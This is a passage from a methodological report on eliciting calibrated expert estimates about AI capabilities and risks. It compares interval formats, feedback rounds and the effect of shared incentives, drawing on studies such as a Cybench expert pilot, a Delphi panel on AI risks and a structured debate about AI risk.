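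A smaller change is to ask for each limit in its own question. For an 80% interval, the organiser asks for a value that the truth has a 90% chance of exceeding, then for one that it has a 90% chance of staying below. Soll and Klayman tested this in 2004 and found slightly less overconfidence than with a single request for a range. They thought that people who consider the limits one at a time sample their knowledge twice and retrieve more varied evidence. Teigen and Jørgensen had different people supply the lower and upper limits. These intervals were wider than those from people who gave both, as we would expect if each limit needs its own search of memory.

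*A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) describes a method called SPIES, short for Subjective Probability Interval Estimates. Instead of naming limits, each person says how likely the truth is to fall in each of a set of bins that cover all possible values. The probabilities have to add up to 100%. For a benchmark score, our expert might give 10% to the bin from 30 to 40, then 25%, 35%, 20% and 10% to the next four, and nothing to the rest. The analyst adds up the three middle bins and gets an 80% interval from 40 to 70.

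In one of their experiments, 103 residents of Pittsburgh forecast the city's high temperature a month ahead in three formats. The intervals from the bins contained the actual temperature significantly more often than ordinary 90% intervals or intervals from separate questions about the two limits. Haran reports that the bins still beat ordinary intervals when the researchers changed the number of bins or the range they covered.

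Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, raise the possibility that people put something in every bin because they feel obliged to, not because they have become less sure of themselves. Suppose our expert adds a token 2% to each of the five bins she considers impossible, and takes that 10% proportionally from the others. The three middle bins now hold 72%, so the analyst has to add another bin to reach 80%, which makes the expert's interval ten points wider even though her opinion hasn't changed.

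To avoid this, Hu and Simmons measured everyone's confidence in the same way. Participants predicted American football results or other people's preferences, and some also distributed probabilities across bins. Everyone then rated their confidence in the prediction or said how likely it was to be right, and in one study they could bet on it. Across ten preregistered studies, filling in the bins sometimes had no effect but usually made people more confident, although Hu and Simmons had expected the opposite. The increase apparently occurred because distributing the probabilities reinforced what people already believed.

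Both sets of results could be right, because Hu and Simmons measured people's confidence in a best guess, while Haran and colleagues measured how often intervals contained the truth. An organiser who needs intervals may care more about how often they contain the truth than about how sure the expert feels. But if some of the extra width comes from token probabilities, it reflects the layout of the form and not the expert's knowledge. Hu and Simmons also failed to replicate another claimed benefit, that practice with bins improves the ordinary intervals people give afterwards.

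In their football study, the width of a person's 90% interval had almost no correlation with willingness to bet on the prediction (−0.05, or −0.11 for intervals calculated from bins). Simple confidence ratings correlated more strongly, at 0.28. The participants were football fans betting small sums, but the result is a reason not to judge how sure an expert is from the width of her interval alone.

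In MOLE, or more-or-less elicitation, a computer shows a person two values, and she chooses the one that seems closer to the truth and says how confident she is in the choice. She never has to give an estimate herself. If she is certain that 135 is closer than 150, the program rules out everything above the midpoint, 142.5. After ten such choices, the remaining values form her interval. Because she starts from a very wide range and cuts it down, uncertainty tends to leave her with a wider interval.

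In the circle experiment, these ranges contained the true number 90.6% of the time, compared with 24% to 29% for the three methods in which students gave their own limits. In one of those three, students saw more extreme values, supposedly from earlier participants, and could revise their answers, but they barely widened their ranges. The MOLE ranges were far wider than any of the others, which must explain much of their higher hit rate. If every number from 100 to 300 was equally likely, a student who answered "110 to 290" each time would have been right about 90% of the time without looking.

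Yet the students' answers were also better informed. The most likely value implied by their choices had a correlation of 0.64 with the true number, while their direct answers had almost none. The pairs came from a range of 0 to 400, which hinted at the scale but couldn't have shown the students which pictures had more circles. Welsh and Begg later tested MOLE against eight methods of direct estimation in four experiments, including a forecasting task, and report that it led to much less overconfidence and more accurate best guesses.

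The results come from different people answering different questions, so the formats can't be ranked by their hit rates. The effort each format takes is easier to compare.

| Format | Calibration | Width | Answers per quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-step question | 68.1% hit rate at 80% among health and ecology experts; 62–67% among the public | Chosen by the expert | 4 |
| Fixed 50%, 70% and 90% intervals | For stock prices, 90% too narrow, 70% about right, 50% too wide | May change too little between levels | 7, with a median |
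| Separate question for each limit | Slightly less overconfident than one request for a range | Wider | 3, with a best guess |
| Bins (SPIES) | Higher hit rate than 90% intervals for temperatures; people no less confident in their best guess | Wider, perhaps partly because of the form | 8 to 10 |
| Repeated choices (MOLE) | 90.6% hit rate for circles, against an assumed confidence of 100% | Much wider | 20 |

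For the cybersecurity panel, ten bins would have raised the count from 200 numbers per round to 500, and MOLE would have required 1,000 choices and ratings. An expert who tires from making so many judgments may lose more accuracy than the better format gains.

### What to ask

The four-step question is a reasonable default. It is short, and it has at least been tested on experts in their own fields. Putting the limits first costs nothing and might help the best guess a little. For the trial of 200 security testers described earlier, an organiser could ask:

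1. Realistically, what is the lowest value that the difference between the two groups could have? What could make it that low?
2. Realistically, what is the highest value it could have? What could make it that high?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that the difference will be between your lowest and highest values?

The organiser asks about reasons because people often overlook evidence against their first idea. Hu and Simmons cite several studies in which direct instructions to consider alternatives or unknowns reduced overconfidence, although some of the interventions they tried themselves did nothing or backfired. The last question avoids the ambiguous "could capture" and allows answers below 50%. A 50% minimum would discourage tiny intervals with hardly any confidence behind them, but an expert who was 40% sure couldn't say so. If she answers 40%, the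 organiser can ask her for a wider interval that she would trust more.

Software should flag a lower limit that is above the upper limit, or a best guess that falls outside the range. In the first two of the 2020 experiments, about a quarter of the sets of answers were incomplete or out of order. The share of usable sets rose to 89% in the third experiment, after the researchers added reminders about the order and a stricter attention check.

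The form must also accept every value that could turn out to be true. Haran recalls an online calculator from Freddie Mac, the American mortgage company, that had prospective buyers enter how fast their home would gain value and rejected any number below zero. Average American house prices then fell for almost three years, at up to 12% a year. A form about uplift that rejects negative numbers would have the same flaw, because access to a model can also slow people down. This matters more for bins and MOLE, because the organiser has to choose the whole range beforehand.

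For one or two quantities that a decision depends on, it may be worth asking again with bins a day or so later as a check. If the two intervals differ a lot, the organiser should ask the expert which one she stands by and why.

### Warning signs in the answers

An expert who states the same confidence on every item may be answering by habit, or she may have decided to give 80% intervals throughout and widened them when she knew less. If her intervals are also all about the same width, on questions that clearly differ in difficulty, she probably hasn't judged each one separately.

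If an expert's lowest and highest values are always equally far from her best guess, she may just be adding and subtracting a customary margin. This makes little sense for some quantities. If her best guess for the damage from an attack is $1 million, the damage could easily be $5 million, but it can't be minus $3 million. If she thinks a step succeeds 95% of the time, the true rate can be at most five percentage points higher but could be much lower.

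Round numbers are harmless when an expert gives limits of 40% and 65% for a benchmark score. They matter more for rare events, where 1% and 5% look close but differ by a factor of five. An expert who gives 5% as her lower limit for every rare event may have picked the smallest number that felt natural. The organiser can ask her to imagine 1,000 attempts and say how many would succeed.

None of the experiments described here tested whether these patterns predict poor calibration, so an organiser shouldn't discard or downweight anyone's answers because of them. A short message before the discussion is enough, such as "You gave 80% for all twelve questions. Are you as sure of your interval for the number of criminal groups as of the one for the test score?"

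## Running the feedback round

Experts should work alone until the analyst has queried any odd answers, and then see what the others wrote. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) compares three established procedures, all of which begin with private estimates and reasons. Working privately at first protects the initial answers from groupthink and from deference to dominant personalities.

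The procedures differ in what happens after the experts give their first answers. In Cooke's Classical Model, the experts get no feedback, and the analyst combines those answers. In SHELF, the panel discusses the question and tries to agree on one distribution. In IDEA, the experts also discuss the question, but each then answers again in private. Hanea and colleagues know of no large experiment that compares the three, so the case for a feedback round depends on evidence about its parts.

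### Choosing what the experts see

With 10 or 20 experts, one graph can show every interval and best guess, so each expert can see whether the panel is spread out evenly or split into two camps. An average hides that difference, and it gives experts a number to move towards without a reason to change their estimates. If the panel is too large to show individual answers, a histogram still shows the camps.

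For four-step answers, the graph also needs to show each expert's original interval and stated confidence. The graph plots converted intervals, so the line next to an expert's codename may be longer or shorter than the interval she gave. Without the original answer, her colleagues can't tell what she claimed.

Experts' written reasons may explain why their estimates differ. Collecting them may also improve accuracy. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) asked 25 people in five groups whether 25 findings from the social and behavioural sciences would hold up if the studies were repeated. Participants who drew on a wider range of reasons were more accurate. This is only a correlation in a small sample, and good forecasters may simply write fuller comments, but it is a reason to collect the comments and pass them on.

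Codenames are meant to stop experts from deferring to a famous colleague and to let them change their minds without embarrassment. In *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, an IDEA exercise on AI and human enhancement, the organisers kept scores anonymous in both rounds to avoid group pressure. But codenames don't hide who says what in a discussion. Wintle and colleagues' participants saw anonymous estimates on a screen and then discussed them face to face for about 15 minutes. Anyone who defends the lowest estimate aloud has probably revealed that it is theirs. The private second answer matters because they can still give a number they wouldn't have admitted to in the room, though it can't remove the influence of an employer or funder that the whole panel shares.

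Written comments preserve anonymity better than live discussion and leave a record, but they are slower, and an expert who doesn't understand a comment may have to wait until the next round for an explanation. Live discussion makes misreadings easier to clear up because experts can ask questions immediately. But confident speakers can take over, and the results depend heavily on the facilitator. According to Hanea and colleagues, nobody has rigorously measured the facilitator's influence. They also found only a handful of studies that compared remote with face-to-face elicitation.

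Organisers should also decide what to do about people who already know the answer. Wintle and colleagues' facilitators asked anyone who was sure of a replication result not to join the discussion of it. An AI panel could include someone who has seen a developer's unpublished test results. That person's knowledge is useful if the organiser only wants the best possible estimate, but sharing it can spoil a question meant to measure the panel's calibration.

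Finally, the second form can be blank or pre-filled with each expert's first answers. Pre-filling saves work, which matters on a form as long as the nine-expert cyber panel's. But it also lets experts finish the second round without thinking about most of the questions, and the organiser can't tell which unchanged answers they reconsidered. A box beside each answer marked "I have looked at this again and want to keep it" would help a little. Better still, the organiser could leave a random half of the answers blank and see whether experts change those more often.

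It seems safer to collect the second answers before the meeting ends, because the OECD's experts described changes in their meeting but never submitted them.

### Answering the question again

If experts' second estimates are better than their first, the improvement could come from thinking about the question again, seeing other people's numbers or hearing their reasons. A study that compares only the two rounds can't separate these effects, and some of them may make estimates worse.

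Asking an expert to answer again can help even without feedback, because the average of two guesses tends to be better than either one if they contain different mistakes. If both guesses are typically off by the same amount and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging them reduces the typical error by only 5%, compared with 29% if the errors were uncorrelated. In a feedback round, though, the analyst usually keeps only the second answer, so the gain from averaging is lost. A pre-filled form would also raise the correlation, since the expert would see her old guess while making the new one.

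Repeated judgement can improve intervals much more. Welsh and Begg (2015), in *Reducing overconfidence in forecasting with repeated judgement elicitation*, tested 158 oil industry employees in the United States and Britain, who forecast commodity prices, share prices and the weather 7 and 28 days ahead. Each person answered ten questions by naming a minimum and a maximum, and ten similar questions using MOLE, in which they repeatedly chose between two values. They were supposed to be certain that every range contained the true value. The ranges they named themselves missed it just over 25% of the time, and the ranges from MOLE just under 7%.

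Nobody in this experiment saw anyone else's answers, so the whole improvement came from the way each person was questioned. But MOLE is very different from filling in the same form twice, and it depends on a starting range that the organiser can get wrong. In the American sample, the range for the silver price was so narrow that some people couldn't have captured the true price whatever they chose, and Welsh and Begg had to drop the question. They deliberately didn't ask for a best guess, because asking can change the width of the range a person gives. The experiment therefore can't show whether best guesses would have improved.

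### Seeing other people's numbers

Showing experts one another's estimates without the reasons behind them can increase agreement without making the group's average more accurate. Suppose three experts guess that a model will score 30%, 50% and 70% on a benchmark. Each then moves halfway towards the average, so the new guesses are 40%, 50% and 60%. The spread has halved, but the average is still 50%. If the true score is 65%, the average is 15 points too low in both rounds.

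The individual experts' average error has fallen slightly, from about 18 points to 15, but the true score was inside the range of their first guesses and is outside the range of their second. The intervals can get worse too. Suppose each expert's interval first extended 10 points either side of the best guess, and all three experts reduce this to 4 points because their guesses are now closer together. One of the three intervals contained the true score in the first round, but none does in the second.

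Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues found a similar pattern in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They paid 144 students in Zurich for accurate answers to factual questions about Switzerland and asked each question five times. Between rounds, some students saw nobody else's answers, some saw the group average, and some saw every answer in their group. When students saw the average or the individual answers, their own answers converged and they became more confident, but their group averages didn't become more accurate.

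This design has a comparison group, which expert panels nearly always lack. The students who answered five times on their own didn't converge in the same way, so seeing other people's numbers caused the convergence. However, the students weren't given the reasons behind those numbers, and few of them are likely to have known much about the questions. An expert learns more from the disagreement of nine colleagues if those colleagues know the field.

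The students gave no intervals, so their hit rates are unknown. The only evidence on interval width comes from the circle experiment, where students barely widened their ranges after seeing more extreme values.

### Hearing the reasons

Seeing other experts' reasons lets an expert decide whether to change her estimate based on those reasons, rather than on how many people disagree with her. Hanea and colleagues report that in a few IDEA datasets, experts held firmly to their first answers and adjusted them only when they heard good reasons. This suggests that they weren't just conforming to the group, although a stubborn expert who is wrong would also keep her first answer.

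The first tests of IDEA as a whole were about geopolitics. In *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) had participants research a possible event, estimate its probability, discuss it, and then give a second estimate privately and anonymously. The results compared well with a simple average of probabilities and with a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if the event occurs. However, some of the differences weren't statistically significant, and the researchers concede that the study may have been too small to detect important effects. They present the findings as conjectures for others to test.

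Discussion can also hurt the average, because it makes people's errors more alike and so less likely to cancel out. Four of the same researchers looked for this effect in the geopolitical data and report in *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* that the loss of independence was modest and that greater accuracy made up for it. Both studies used probabilities of events that either happened or didn't, so their results apply to the accuracy of a best guess and don't show whether discussion makes intervals wider or raises their hit rate.

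A later ecology study, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), did measure intervals. The researchers randomly divided 76 people with varying knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef into eight groups, who worked remotely and answered 14 four-step questions about future measurements. Half the questions concerned living things, such as the density of starfish on Rib Reef (the worked example in the IDEA guide), and half concerned physical conditions, such as the discharge of a river. Monitoring programmes later supplied the true values, and the researchers scored how far each best guess was from the truth, as well as the hit rate and width of the intervals.

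The pooled judgement of a group was almost always better than that of its individual members. This supports averaging, which doesn't require a second round. The reason to run one is that feedback and discussion further improved both individual and group judgements, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording.

The reef study is the most relevant evidence for the procedure in this report, because it used the same question format, real quantities and people who mostly knew something about the subject. But all eight groups went through the full procedure. Without a group that answered twice and saw no feedback in between, we can't say how much of the improvement came from the reasons, and how much from the numbers or from extra time to look things up. Fourteen questions is also a small number for judging an individual's calibration, since one extra hit raises the hit rate by seven percentage points.

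Laboratory evidence on intervals is less encouraging. In *A Comparison of Strategies for Reducing Interval Overconfidence in Group Judgments*, Plous (1995) tested several ways for groups to discuss their intervals. The groups remained clearly overconfident, and combining the intervals of people who had worked separately worked better than discussion.

The two results may be compatible. A colleague who knows last year's starfish count can correct a best guess in one sentence, but colleagues with the same training and sources are unlikely to notice that everyone's intervals are too narrow. Plous's groups also had to produce a joint answer, while IDEA's experts went back to private ones. An organiser can reasonably expect a good discussion to improve best guesses on questions that experts could misread or that depend on scattered facts, but has much less reason to expect it to correct overconfidence.

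If the intervals narrow in the second round, the organiser should ask why. New evidence is a good reason to narrow an interval. Seeing that others gave similar answers is a much weaker reason, especially if they read the same reports. A useful question to include on the second form is "What did you learn that made you surer?"

### Two groups and five hacking puzzles

Murray and colleagues' Cybench pilot, published in March 2025, shows how discussion can bring a group into agreement while estimates across the whole panel move apart. The pilot followed the IDEA protocol, but participants gave a single probability each time, so there are no intervals to score.

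In the scenario, a criminal group sends carefully targeted emails to people at a large American company, gets into its systems and installs malware. The experts estimated only the chance that the group would succeed in developing and deploying the malware, assuming the earlier steps had worked. Professional forecasters in a separate study had put this chance at 25% without AI, and the organisers gave the experts that figure as a baseline.

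Five Cybench tasks represented the model's capabilities. The fastest human team took 7 minutes to solve the easiest task and 5.5 hours to solve the hardest. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one the model could solve.

Murray and colleagues invited 20 people to a two-hour online workshop. Eleven accepted, but two of them couldn't attend and two left after an hour. The researchers split the experts into two groups so that everyone would have a chance to speak, and separated colleagues from the same organisation. The experts spent 15 minutes on each task: seven and a half minutes reading about it and entering a first estimate with a short reason, five looking at one another's answers and discussing them, and two and a half entering a second estimate.

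The fourth task, Just Another Pickle Jail, required breaking out of a restricted Python environment. Group A's three estimates were 55%, 40% and 60% before the discussion and 60%, 55% and 60% after it. In group B, two people started at 35% and 32% and both finished at 33%. The range of answers shrank from 20 points to 5 in group A and from 3 points to zero in group B, but the difference between the group averages grew from about 18 points to 25.

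Anyone who saw only one group would have thought the discussion had succeeded and concluded that experts agree on a chance of about 58% (group A) or 33% (group B). The average of all five second estimates was 48%, seven points from the nearest answer.

The appendix has the individual answers for all five tasks, from which we can calculate the group averages.

| Task and fastest human time | Group A, first → second (%) | Group B, first → second (%) | A minus B, first → second (points) |
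|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun, 7 min | 30.0 → 28.3 | 41.8 → 27.0 | −11.8 → 1.3 |
| Network Tools, 42 min | 43.0 → 41.5 | 27.4 → 27.7 | 15.6 → 13.8 |
| Unbreakable, 123 min | 40.0 → 39.0 | 30.0 → 30.0 | 10.0 → 9.0 |
| Just Another Pickle Jail, 244 min | 51.7 → 58.3 | 33.5 → 33.0 | 18.2 → 25.3 |
| Frog WAF, 330 min | 70.0 → 71.7 | 37.5 → 38.0 | 32.5 → 33.7 |

The groups' estimates moved apart most clearly on the fourth task. The gap narrowed slightly on the second and third tasks and hardly changed on the fifth. Much of the final disagreement was therefore already present in people's first estimates.

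But those first estimates weren't independent after the first task, because each group had already discussed the earlier tasks. A member of group B, explaining a first estimate on the last task, wrote that the discussion had changed the question to "is this challenge representative of a real network environment" more than whether the task was hard. So the discussion of one task probably affected the answers to the next. An organiser who wants independent first estimates has to collect all of them before any discussion.

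The groups had settled on different arguments. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is messier than isolated hacking puzzles, and that few people know how to get the most out of a model. Both arguments are sensible, but the study can't show which deserves more weight because there is no true value to compare the estimates with. Murray and colleagues treat group B's figures as a cautious lower bound.

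All of this rests on the answers of seven experts for the first two tasks and only five for the other three. Randomly dividing five people with these first estimates for the fourth task into groups of three and two would, one time in five, put all the higher estimates in one group and all the lower ones in the other. The split between the groups could therefore easily reflect who was in each.

Some experts had also misread the question, and conversations after the workshop led Murray and colleagues to exclude two people's answers. In group B, one person's estimate for the easiest task fell from 75% to 30% after the discussion. Colleagues may have cleared up a misreading, which is one purpose of the discussion. Other ambiguities remained. Experts asked how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. Some also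 felt inclined to raise their estimates from one task to the next because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

Murray and colleagues conclude from these answers that the models available at the time would raise the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The second range mostly reflects the gap between the two groups' answers, and neither group agreed on it.

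The use of separate groups is still worth copying. It takes few extra resources and lets the organiser see whether a different conversation would have led to a different answer. If two groups finish far apart, the organiser can exchange their written reasons and ask for a third private estimate. That would have let group B answer the point about unskilled criminals and group A answer the point about messy real work.

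### Three rounds with 272 experts

A much larger panel needs a different kind of feedback. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 AI experts from 37 countries, with one round a month from September to November 2025. The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-assisted weapons, and mostly rated only those they knew about. To rate a risk's severity over the next five years, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

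Between rounds, the experts received histograms of everyone's ratings, along with an AI-generated summary followed by the anonymous written comments, and could then revise their ratings. They never met, but some used the comments to argue with one another. One expert dismissed other people's explanation of biased AI systems as "hand-waving", and another was surprised that so few had rated the arts sector as vulnerable to toxic content.

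Summaries save time when there are hundreds of comments, but they can show experts where the majority stands before they have read a single argument. For example, experts read in one summary about AI systems that pursue their own goals that "skepticism dominates" the comments on whether modest safety measures would be enough. An error in a summary would also mislead the whole panel in the same way. The experts could open the full comments underneath, and an organiser should always make that possible.

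In the final results, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments take no additional measures. The main text doesn't report how much the ratings changed between rounds, so we can't tell what effect the feedback had. We can't infer it from the final agreement in November either, because the experts may already have agreed in September.

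Two features of the study would make any movement hard to interpret. First, to reduce the burden on experts, Saeri and colleagues included each expert's earlier answers on the form in later rounds. Experts may have left ratings unchanged because they stood by them or because it was easiest. Second, only 214 people (79%) completed all three rounds. If those who left tended to hold unusual views, the remaining ratings would be closer together even if nobody had changed an answer. To measure movement, an analyst should compare only people who answered the same question in both rounds, which is still possible because the data are public.

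Saeri and colleagues consider the experts' disagreement about who is vulnerable to AI risks largely factual, so better evidence could reduce it, but they see disagreement about who is responsible for dealing with those risks as largely about values. Another round of histograms might still make answers about responsibility more alike, but it can't bring them closer to a true value because there isn't one. On severity, the experts still differed sharply at the end over how likely the catastrophic outcomes were.

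### Eight weeks of argument

A few histograms or five minutes of talk may not be a fair test of whether hearing reasons changes people's estimates. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a longer project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI spent eight weeks reading, writing to one another and talking on video calls. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with excellent track records. The other eleven were specialists worried about AI. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried specialist spent 31.

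At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 0.10%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, so the worried group's estimate was still about 170 times the sceptics', down from 250 times. Many of the participants who changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the arguments they had heard during the project.

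Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. The two sides also searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds, but one of the best they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. They disagreed mainly about basic assumptions rather than the near future. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been bad for the others.

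There was also a hint of social influence. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. There can be good reasons to follow well-informed peers, but if everyone in a group waits for the others to do so first, outside arguments won't have much effect.

Panels on AI capabilities usually address more concrete questions than this, so their disagreements should be easier to reduce. A single discussion corrected the starfish panel's outlying answer, but the project shows that even 80 hours may change very little when people already understand one another and weigh the same evidence differently. An organiser in this situation should report both positions and stop adding rounds, because further pressure to agree would only hide the disagreement.

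### Telling experts how they did

None of this feedback tells experts whether they were right. Outcome feedback does, so it can reveal overconfidence that the whole panel shares.

The longest record of experts who could check their own intervals in this way comes from finance. For years, researchers asked the chief financial officers of American companies for 80% intervals on the stock market's return over the next year. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey reported that only 36% of the intervals contained the actual return. These executives follow the market as part of their job and could easily look up the actual return a year later.

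*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) followed executives who took part repeatedly, using 14,800 forecasts made over 12 years. Executives whose interval had missed the actual return gave considerably wider intervals afterwards. But they had been so overconfident at the start that even these wider intervals were much too narrow.

This evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. All the executives were predicting the same stock index, so nearly all of them missed together in a year with a crash, and twelve years contain only about a dozen separate annual returns. The 36% hit rate might have been quite different in a calmer period, but it is so far below 80% that bad luck alone is unlikely to explain it.

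The executives also got their feedback slowly and had to look it up themselves. An organiser could do better by returning each expert's answers next to the true values, with her hit rate and average stated confidence. It is uncertain whether this would help a panel. Hanea and colleagues found some studies of undergraduates that support training with feedback, but no formal study showing that it works in a structured elicitation.

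Quick feedback is easier to get in AI than in most fields because developers publish new benchmark scores every few weeks. Before the main panel estimates uplift, an organiser could ask its members for four-step answers to 20 test questions (ones whose answers the organiser already knows or soon will) and show them their results. The questions should cover different models, developers and kinds of task. Otherwise one surprise could cause many misses and lead the experts to widen their intervals far too much.

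Outcome feedback may also change the minds of people whom arguments didn't persuade. The sceptics in the eight-week project said that real demonstrations of dangerous AI capabilities would change their views, although the theoretical case hadn't. Most of the project's questions resolve by 2030, and both groups will then see whose forecasts were better. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that it is still unclear how much a good record on those questions should count when the same people estimate the risk up to 2100.

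## Panels whose members share incentives

If outcome feedback shows that a whole panel guessed too low, the organiser still has to find out why. The experts may all have read the same reports, learned to think about the problem in the same way, or had something to gain from a low answer. Any of these can cause shared error, the part of the experts' error that is common to all of them and that averaging their answers doesn't cancel.

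Experts who share information need evidence they haven't seen, such as the results of an unpublished trial, and experts who share training need a colleague who approaches the problem differently. A shared incentive is a reward or penalty, such as one from a common employer or funder, that pushes several experts' answers the same way. Experts who share an incentive may already understand the evidence, so more of it won't help much if an honest answer could hurt their careers.

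Incentives can affect estimates even when panelists answer honestly. An engineer who owns shares in her company may check a disappointing result more carefully than a pleasing one. Hiding her name from her employer might help if she doubts the official view but keeps quiet, but it won't help if she sincerely believes a convenient answer.

Hanea and colleagues recommend choosing experts who differ in knowledge, age, experience and gender, because such differences tend to go with different ways of thinking. This mainly addresses shared information and training. Experts of different ages and disciplines can still share incentives if they all work for the same company.

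### What shared error costs

Suppose each expert's error has variance σ² and any two experts' errors have correlation *r*. The average of *n* experts' estimates then has error variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, compared with σ²/*n* if their errors were independent. So averaging *n* correlated experts gives the same error variance as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, nine experts are equivalent to 9/5 = 1.8 independent experts.

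| Correlation between errors | 9 experts are worth | 20 experts are worth | Upper limit for any panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 20.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Organisers rarely know *r*, because estimating it takes many questions with known answers. But the table shows that with even a modest correlation, extra experts from the same background add little information.

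The formula assumes that errors are as likely to be too high as too low, so the error that experts share would cancel over a long series of questions. But an incentive may push predictions in the same direction on every question. Suppose nine experts each predict a benchmark score. Their individual errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a shared incentive lowers every prediction by another 10. One expert's typical error (the root mean square) is √(10² + 10²) = 14.1 points. Averaging all nine predictions reduces the individual part to 3.3 points but leaves the shared part at 10, so the typical error of the average is 10.5 points, and it would still be 10.0 with 900 such experts.

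The shared incentive also makes the intervals miss the true score more often. If the experts' own errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, an 80% interval has to extend 12.8 points either side of the best guess. Even if every expert gets this width exactly right, only about 60% of the intervals contain the true score, because the incentive has moved each one down by 10 points. A shift of half a standard deviation would give a hit rate of 75%, and a shift of two would give 24%.

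### Which of the four answers an incentive changes

An incentive can affect the best guess, the width of the interval or the stated confidence without affecting all three. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that might succeed at more than half of a set of dangerous tasks. An employee's honest best guess is that the model's success rate is 42%, with 80% confidence that it is between 30% and 56%.

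She could lower all three values by ten points. She could also keep her best guess at 42% and lower only the upper limit, to 49%. An organiser who looks at the average best guess would see nothing unusual, although her interval would no longer reach the threshold. Or she could keep both limits and claim 95% confidence. When the analyst converts her interval to 80% confidence by shrinking it in proportion, it narrows to roughly 32% to 54%, even though she didn't change the limits.

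Incentives can also change the width of intervals. A consultant may give a narrow range because clients pay for certainty, while an official who expects blame if the true value falls outside the range may answer "between 5% and 90%".

An organiser should count the misses on each side of the intervals, because the hit rate alone can't distinguish intervals shifted by a shared incentive from intervals that are too narrow. If the nine experts had centred their intervals correctly but made them a third too narrow, about 61% would contain the truth, almost the same as when the incentive moved them down by ten points. But the narrow intervals would miss about 20% of the time on each side, while the shifted intervals have the true value above them 39% of the time and below them only 1% of the time.

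### Why peer feedback doesn't remove it

The nine experts see one another's predictions, which have different individual errors but all contain the same 10-point shift. As in the earlier example of three experts, moving halfway towards the group average leaves that average unchanged, in this case 10 points too low. If the experts keep their intervals the same width, the hit rate rises from 60% to about 69% because their individual errors are smaller. But if they take the agreement as a reason to halve their intervals, the hit rate falls to about 26%.

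The written reasons may not help either, because an employee who suspects that the model is close to a threshold can leave out her reasons for thinking so. Her colleagues then read several good reasons for a low estimate and few for a high one, and become more confident. A facilitator can ask what might make the value high, as IDEA recommends, but this only helps if someone is willing to answer.

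Agreement isn't evidence of a shared incentive, though. The groups in the Cybench pilot also converged, even after the organisers had separated colleagues from the same organisation. The geopolitical study *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* found that discussion reduced independence only slightly, but it didn't test groups whose members all had the same stake in the answer.

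### When reputation rewards agreement, and when it rewards standing out

A forecaster who doesn't care what the answer is can still have an incentive, because she wants people to think well of her. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) compares two theories of how such forecasters behave.

In the theory of reputational cheap talk, an audience judges how well informed a forecaster is from her forecast and the eventual result. Suppose everyone publicly expects a model to score 50% on a benchmark, but a forecaster has private evidence that points to 70%. She trusts both equally, so her honest forecast is 60%. If the audience assumes she is honest, it can work out that her evidence pointed to 70%, and it will be impressed if the score is near 70%. But she expects a score of about 60%, so she would look better informed if the audience thought her evidence had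 pointed to 60%. She can give that impression by forecasting 55%.

In the version published in 2006, this is the case in which forecasters shade their answers towards the prior mean, the value people expected before anyone received private evidence. An audience that understands the game won't take a forecast of 55% at face value. The theory predicts that once the audience's expectations are correct, forecasts are no longer shaded but become imprecise. The expert might convey only that she expects a fairly high score.

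The other theory is about winner-take-all contests, in which only the most accurate forecaster gets a prize. If most people forecast about 50%, someone who says 52% has many rivals to beat even when the true score is 52%. Our expert might do better with 70%. She is less likely to be close, but if the score is that high, few others will be close either. The forecasts therefore end up too far apart.

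Concern for reputation could push AI experts' estimates closer together or further apart. A researcher whose colleagues remember every mistake has reason to stay near the consensus, while a commentator has reason to depart from it, since one correct prediction that nobody else made may bring fame. An organiser therefore can't judge how much the experts know from the spread of their estimates alone.

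The first theory has some experimental support. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani had participants report to evaluators who later compared the reports with the truth. Reporters were more likely to be truthful when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, although other results didn't fit standard theory. If expert panels behave the same way, shading should be worst when a field already has a settled view.

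Both theories assume that the answer becomes known. The answers to many questions about uplift never will, so colleagues can only judge an expert by whether her estimate sounds reasonable. This probably gives experts more reason to stay close to the consensus, though codenames should weaken that incentive.

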